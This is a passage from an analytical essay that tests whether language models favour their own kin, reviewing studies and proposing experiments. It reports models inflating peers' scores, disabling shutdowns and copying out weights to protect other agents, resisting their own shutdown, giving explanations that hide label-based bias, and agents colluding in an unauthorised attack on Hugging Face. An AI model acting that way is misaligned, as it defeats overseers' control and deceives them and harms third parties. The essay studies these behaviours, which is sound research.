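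A model may also help its copies because developers rewarded it for its team's success. If every team in training consisted of copies of one model, "help your teammates" and "help your copies" would have earned the same rewards, so the training record could not show which the model had learned. Telling them apart would require putting the model on a mixed team or putting a copy of it on the opposing side.

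### Predictions that differ

The table compares these four explanations with a selected disposition to help kin and with a lineage goal. Each prediction is for a model that fits only one of the six, though a real model could combine several.

| Source of the behaviour | Relatedness | Cost | False identity labels | Unrelated recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected disposition to help kin | Help rises with relatedness where past cues tracked it | Help falls as *c*/*b* rises, under conditions like those of past selection | Work only if labels were a cue during selection | Little help unless they show the cue |
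| Lineage goal | Help goes to whatever the system counts as its line | Accepts any cost that leaves the line better off | Work until the system checks them | Help only when it benefits the line |
| Preservation as a means | Matters only if relatives are more useful for the task | Accepts costs up to the value of the task | Matter if they suggest a shared aim | Help if they are equally useful |
| Correlated choice | Similar reasoning matters, descent does not | Help stops when *c* exceeds (2*q* − 1)*b* | Work if they make matching choices seem likelier | Help if they reason alike and have a choice to make |
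| Imitation of human loyalty | Help follows the relationship in the description | Follows the story, which may call for great sacrifice | Work about as well as true ones | Help if the text presents them as friends or family |
| Training to cooperate | No effect among teammates, unless training teams were all copies | Follows the costs and rewards of training | Little effect unless they mark team membership | Help if they are teammates |

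The most useful experiment would vary the label and the weights independently. An instance would meet real copies labelled as copies, real copies labelled as strangers, strangers labelled as strangers, and strangers labelled as copies. If it helps whoever is labelled a copy, regardless of their weights, that suggests it is either imitating or trusting a label it cannot check. Giving it a reliable way to check would help to separate these explanations, since an instance with a lineage goal would have a reason to use it. If the instance instead helps real copies regardless of their label, it must be recognising them by some cue, such as writing style. The investigator would still have to rule out correlated choice by including recipients that make no decision.

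Sacrifice is harder to test well. A model that gives up imaginary points in a written scenario loses nothing that affects its copying, and a story can portray any level of generosity. The sacrifice should at least reduce the model's success at something that training has rewarded, and the experimenter should vary the size of the sacrifice over a wide range, because a single generous act fits all six rows of the table.

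## Testing for kin-directed behaviour in language models

By late 2026, researchers had observed language models comforting one another, giving up resources for one another and protecting one another from shutdown. Some of this behaviour favoured a model's own family. To count as kin-directed in Hamilton's sense, help has to depend on relatedness as well as on cost and benefit, so an experiment has to vary the three separately. Suppose a model gives computing time to a copy of itself more often than to an unrelated model. If the copy would finish its job with the extra time in 90 per cent of cases and the unrelated model in 30 per cent, helping the copy brings three times the benefit, so a model indifferent to kinship could make the same choice.

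Experiments also have to vary an agent's label separately from its actual weights, because an instance normally cannot inspect another agent's weights. It can rely only on the information in its prompt and what it infers from the other agent's writing.

Tests can compare how a model treats related models with how it treats humans and unrelated models. Humans carry none of the model's weights, so its treatment of them gives a baseline for how much it protects or assists others in general. Its treatment of unrelated models helps show whether it favours all AI systems or only its own family.

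### Welfare regard in five models

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. By welfare regard they mean a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for those others' own sake. They measured only whether behaviour looked like this, not what caused it. (All three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.)

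The study had seven settings. As a manager, the model could comfort a subagent that had received abusive comments on its code. In three coworker settings, it could give another agent scarce resources, though this would set back its own task. In the remaining three, it could help a peer struggling with a mathematical proof, add protections to an experiment that might distress another model, or intervene as a monitor when one agent was hostile to another. Across the settings, Claude showed apparent regard in 38 per cent of cases, and the other models did so in 27 to 32 per cent.

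Claude and Gemini treated models from their own families better than the other companies' models, while Grok treated its own family worse. Claude showed regard for Claude models 48 per cent of the time and for the other companies' models 36 per cent of the time. Averaged across settings, no model's gap between its own family and the others exceeded 13 percentage points.

These averages hide a lot of variation between settings. Claude showed a preference in five of the seven settings but almost none in the manager and peer settings, and the gap in the monitor setting did not replicate. Gemini's preference came mainly from the manager and peer settings. If both models have a general disposition to help kin, it would be odd for it to appear in such different settings.

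Across all five models, Gemini received the most regard and Grok the least. Gemini's kindness to Gemini may therefore partly have the same cause as other models' kindness to it, and Grok's harshness towards Grok may not be about kinship either. A fairer measure would subtract how unrelated models treat the recipient. For example, if Grok helps Grok 10 points less than it helps others, and unrelated models also help Grok 10 points less, there is no difference left for relatedness to explain.

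The most informative part of the study separated the partner's name from the underlying model. In one coworker setting, Cassel and colleagues found that Claude shared resources 51 per cent of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but 15 per cent of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a statistically robust effect, even though the two models behaved differently as partners. For example, GPT-5.5 asked for resources less often.

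So the study measures a response to a marker, and a model's name is an easy marker to fake. How well the response tracks relatedness depends on who uses the name. Suppose half the agents on a platform are Claude models that carry a disposition to help, the other half lack it, and Claude shares at the two rates above based only on the label. If every agent is labelled correctly, 51/(51 + 15), or 77 per cent, of Claude's help goes to other carriers, and *r* = (0.77 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.55. If the other agents all start calling themselves Claude, everyone receives help at the same rate and *r* falls to zero, although Claude's behaviour has not changed.

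Claude seldom gave the partner's name as its reason for sharing or keeping resources, so an investigator who relied on a model's explanations would miss most of the bias. When the partner appeared as Claude, it justified sharing as efficient in 76 per cent of sessions. When the partner appeared as another model, it said it was keeping the resources to focus on its own task in 87 per cent of sessions. It rated the ability of both partners at about 75 out of 100. Across all settings, Claude acknowledged that the recipient's identity influenced it in about 10 per cent of transcripts with a Claude recipient and denied it in about 3 per cent.

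### Cost, distress and size

Cassel and colleagues also varied the loss caused by helping, though only for Claude. As a monitor, Claude could intervene in a hostile exchange between two agents, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. In the three of six exchanges where the number of unreviewed conversations made any difference, Claude always intervened when it was below three and intervened less as it rose towards 200. Hamilton's rule also predicts less help when the loss is greater, but so does almost every sensible account of helping. And the loss here falls on the people or agents in the other conversations, whereas Hamilton's *c* is a loss to the helper's own reproduction.

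In another test, Claude could continue its own work or abandon it to help a peer whose messages expressed one of five levels of distress. It kept working when distress was absent or moderate and almost always helped when distress was high. Claude could have been responding to how much the peer would benefit, if an agent in greater distress gains more from help. It could equally have learned the habit from human writing, in which people usually help someone who sounds desperate.

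The effect of model size is harder to explain by kinship, because a larger model from another company is no more closely related to Claude than a smaller one. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build potentially distressing experiments on 66 open models, giving no information about their size except what was in their names. Claude tended to express more concern about models with more parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). Size predicted concern better than the models' ability did. In one case Claude went ahead because "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". These results make more sense if Claude associates size with the capacity to suffer.

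Instructions could override the effect of the recipient's identity. In one coworker setting, Cassel and colleagues told Claude that allocating capacity among all the agents was part of its job, and it shared almost every time. When they told it to concentrate on its own service, it hardly shared. The recipient's identity made the most difference when the job description was minimal. A test for kin-directed help therefore has to avoid instructions that push helping to its maximum or minimum, where relatedness can't have a visible effect.

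### When similarity predicts a partner's choice

A shared name might matter to a model because it suggests that the other agent will reason in the same way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of similarity directly by having nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before choosing, the model received a score from 0 to 100 per cent for its similarity to the other player.

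Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 per cent, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached some point between 60 and 80 per cent. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score and GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent but never at higher scores, which is the opposite of what loyalty to copies would produce. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

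Kundu and colleagues propose a model of this reasoning in which a player who considers changing strategy expects the partner to make the same change with probability *s*, the similarity score. Suppose both players start out defecting, and cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*. Switching to cooperation then pays when

*sb* > *c*

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness, but the player wants only its own payoff. The condition is easier to meet than the (2*q* − 1)*b* > *c* that applies to matching choices, because a partner who does not match is assumed to keep defecting rather than do the opposite of what the player does. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, similarity must be just over one third, whereas the chance of matching must be just over two thirds. The language models made both assumptions, but more often assumed that the partner would keep defecting.

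The models' written reasoning supports the interpretation that they acted out of self-interest. They regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. As the score rose, they more often reasoned that similar players would make the same decision. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to share its reasoning, not on whether the two are the same model.

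Some models respond to similarity scores largely regardless of what the scores measure. Gemini and Claude changed their behaviour even when the score reflected only random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. A model that reacts to the mere mention of similarity could appear to favour kin when a test prompt mentions a shared ancestor.

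### Protecting other models from shutdown

Correlated choice is a weaker explanation when the recipient has no decision to make. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses studied such cases in 2026 and called the behaviour they found peer-preservation (described in Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Seven models worked as agents for a fictional company, OpenBrain, where each had to assess another AI agent or manage the files that held that agent's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down. The models were not instructed to prevent this.

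All seven models protected the other agent at significant rates, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown or saving its weights. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good history with the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro saved the other agent's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

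On the face of it, this is the best evidence of lineage-preserving behaviour in language models. In the standard version of the experiment, the two agents shared a family name, such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2, and some models made considerable efforts to save the other agent's weights. Protecting the other agent meant doing their assigned task badly, so they were not protecting it in order to complete the task. Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of reaching a goal. Google DeepMind researchers had found that such language accounted for much of the self-preservation in earlier tests.

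However, the models' treatment of another agent also depended on their history with it, which is distinct from relatedness. Each model read a record of 47 rounds of games with the other agent, which gave that agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The family name was the same in each case, so it could not explain differences in treatment. All seven models gave some protection even to agents that had treated them badly, but much more to trusted partners. This looks more like loyalty to a colleague than to a relative, although animals can have both.

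Models also protected themselves more when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time with a peer and 1 per cent of the time without one. If it aimed only for at least one member of its lineage to survive, a relative's presence should have made its own survival less important. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner".

A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, varied the design. In one version, the models' real developers replaced OpenBrain, so that GPT-5.2 worked for OpenAI and Claude for Anthropic. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the company being obviously fictional, as it might if the models were role-playing. Another version changed the other agent's family. Gemini, for example, faced agents named Gemini, Claude, Llama or the fictitious Alpha. In a third, the model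 had to choose between saving an AI agent's weights and saving a human partner's important file, with both partners at a trust score of 9.5. A further control replaced the weights with a customer database, to test whether models rescue anything that looks valuable.

These are the right kinds of control, but changing the other agent's model family only changes the name it is given. The other agent consists of a name, a written history and prepared files, so no experiment of this kind can show that a model recognises its own weights. It is also odd to treat the rescue as an attempt to save a lineage, because if the two agents shared the same weights, the rescuing model would already be running on another copy. In one published transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the trust score and the long cooperative relationship as its reasons for a rescue, not a shared origin.

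Other researchers later repeated the original experiment with five of the models and again found that the models gave more protection to agents with a better history. They then kept the history the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, protection did not differ significantly between humans and AI agents.

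This counts against a kinship reading. If relatedness were driving the behaviour, the AI agent with the same family name should have received more protection than the human employee, who has no place in the model's lineage. A general reluctance to harm a trusted colleague predicts about the same protection for both, as does imitation of stories in which people stand by their friends.

The result does not rule out a modest preference for kin. With 50 runs in each condition and rates near one half, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 20 percentage points, so a gap like Claude's 12 points in the welfare study could easily go undetected in a single comparison. A crude rule could also have evolved because it benefited relatives and now extend to humans, just as birds feed cuckoo chicks. But that would require a past in which trusted partners were usually relatives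 and helping them led to more copies, and no one has shown that these models had one.

Song said that the team did not know why the models behaved as they did. The researchers' possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, safety training that taught the models to apply the idea of harm too broadly, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. None of these explanations depends on selection among lineages.

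### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents made sacrifices for one another during a test that was not designed to study cooperation. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning with a colleague from Redwood Research and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

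Some agents risked or gave up their own runs to obtain information that might help the others. They also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice them trying to free-ride on the group's work. Many referred to the others as peers or as a collective. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, so most of them were, in effect, near-clones of one another.

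That figure is weak evidence about whether the agents preferred their own kind, because an agent that helped others at random would have helped an instance of the same model 19 times out of 20. Suppose the research model had a disposition to help and the other models in the group did not. The disposition would be as common among the recipients of random help as in the whole group (0.95 in both), so *r* within the group would be zero. Measured against all the AI models in the world, *r* would be high, because few models outside the group would share the disposition. Which value matters depends on which agents' copies compete with each other, and these agents were not competing to be copied.

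Their stated motives were mostly practical. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their work, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours, while 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. The figures cover reasons for joining the attack, so they do not show why particular agents gave up their runs.

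The volunteers often had less to lose than the word "sacrifice" suggests. Other agents looked for volunteers with little computing budget left, and some volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of a passing score. One with plenty of budget left hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents also pressured one another to keep their promises. Another agent withdrew from a risky trial because it judged the danger to its own task greater than the likely benefit.

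An example with invented numbers shows why such cases hardly test relatedness. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of completing its own task, and by giving up it can raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Measured in completed tasks, *c* = 0.02 and *b* = 300 × 0.01 = 3. Hamilton's rule favours the sacrifice if *r* is greater than 0.02/3, or about 0.007. Exact copies easily meet this condition, but so does almost any group in which helpers are very slightly more likely than average to help other helpers. If 95 per cent of a population is disposed to help, the condition is met once about 95.03 per cent of the recipients are.

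A much stricter test would have an agent give up its own 60 per cent chance of success to raise one other agent's chance by 70 percentage points. Here *c*/*b* is 0.6/0.7, so the sacrifice requires an *r* above 0.86. If agents made it for exact copies but not for fine-tuned relatives or strangers, relatedness would be a serious candidate explanation. The incident included no controlled comparison of this kind.

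These sums also measure completed tasks rather than reproduction. Success could help the lineage if the developer trained later models on successful runs or kept the models that scored best, but this would need evidence. What is known suggests that the agents' joint effort did not help their lineage, since OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

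Training may explain the cooperation more directly. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some of their training, and METR thought this might explain why they readily accepted assignments, but the question was outside the scope of the investigation. Cassel and colleagues note that some commentators also attribute the behaviour to training with multiple agents, while others think the agents were following a policy that all of them would benefit from committing to in advance. Cassel and colleagues also suggest that the agents may have regarded the whole group as one self. On that view, no agent was making a sacrifice for another individual, just as a skin cell is not altruistic when it is shed. All of these accounts fit a population dominated by one model, so observing such a population cannot show which is correct.

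### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could give an agent a computing budget for its own task and let it transfer part of the budget to another agent that has run out. The agent should have been trained with rewards for success at similar tasks, so that giving budget away lowers its chance of achieving something it has learned to pursue. Trial runs without transfers would show how much each amount of computing raises either agent's chance of success. The experimenter could then set *c*/*b*, the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain, to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 by changing the size of the transfer and the difficulty of the tasks. The 1.2 setting is a useful check because Hamilton's rule does not favour helping even an exact copy at that ratio.

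The four recipients should differ in descent and in willingness to help, so that the effects of each can be separated. If the actor is a model that readily helps, two recipients would be an exact copy of it and a copy fine-tuned to stop helping. The other two would be unrelated models, one that helps and one that does not. If helpers make up half the population, *r* is 1 for both helpers and −1 for both non-helpers, whatever their ancestry. The experimenter would present each recipient under the actor's model name, under another model's name and with no name.

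Four recipients, three labels and five ratios make 60 combinations. At 100 runs each, the experiment needs 6,000 runs, or 500 for each pairing of recipient and label. The margin of error for a difference between two pairings is then about 6 percentage points, small enough to detect a preference the size of Claude's. A further set of runs would use human recipients with the same need and the same chance of benefiting.

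Some additional changes would test the rival explanations one at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it supports if helping changes |
|---|---|
| The same recipient appears under a different name | Imitation, or trust in a label |
| Unnamed copies replace unnamed strangers | Recognition through writing style or another cue |
| The recipient no longer has a matching choice to make | Correlated choice |
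| The recipient moves from the actor's team to the opposing one | Training to cooperate |
| The recipient's work no longer contributes to the actor's task | Preservation as a means |
| A reliable identity check shows that a supposed copy is a stranger | A lineage goal, if the actor chose to pay for the check |

The identity check should use a little computing time, so that a model choosing to run it shows some concern for who the recipient is. The experimenter should also include a case in which helping a copy would lead to the loss of the stored weights, since a model with a lineage goal would withhold help there, while a model with only a habit of helping copies would still give it.

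None of these comparisons can show that selection produced the disposition, because a developer could have trained in the same behaviour. Showing this requires an experiment over several generations, like the one with simulated robots. The experimenter would start with many variants of one small language model that differ in how readily they help, put them in groups with an *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1, and copy each variant in proportion to the number of tasks it completed. Groups would compete for places in the next generation across the whole population, so that copies did not merely take places from one another. In control populations, the experimenter would choose which variants to copy at random.

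With *c*/*b* at 0.25, helping should spread in the groups where *r* is 0.5 or 1 and decline where it is 0. With *c*/*b* at 0.75, it should spread only where *r* is 1. If helping spreads just as much when copying is random, the cause is retraining between generations or chance rather than selection. The models that evolved to help could then go through the budget experiment. If they help any teammate and never spend any of their budget on the identity check, they have evolved a disposition to help that happens to benefit kin. If they spend budget on the check, refuse to help strangers who carry their name, and sacrifice a copy when that saves the stored weights, they have something much closer to a lineage goal.
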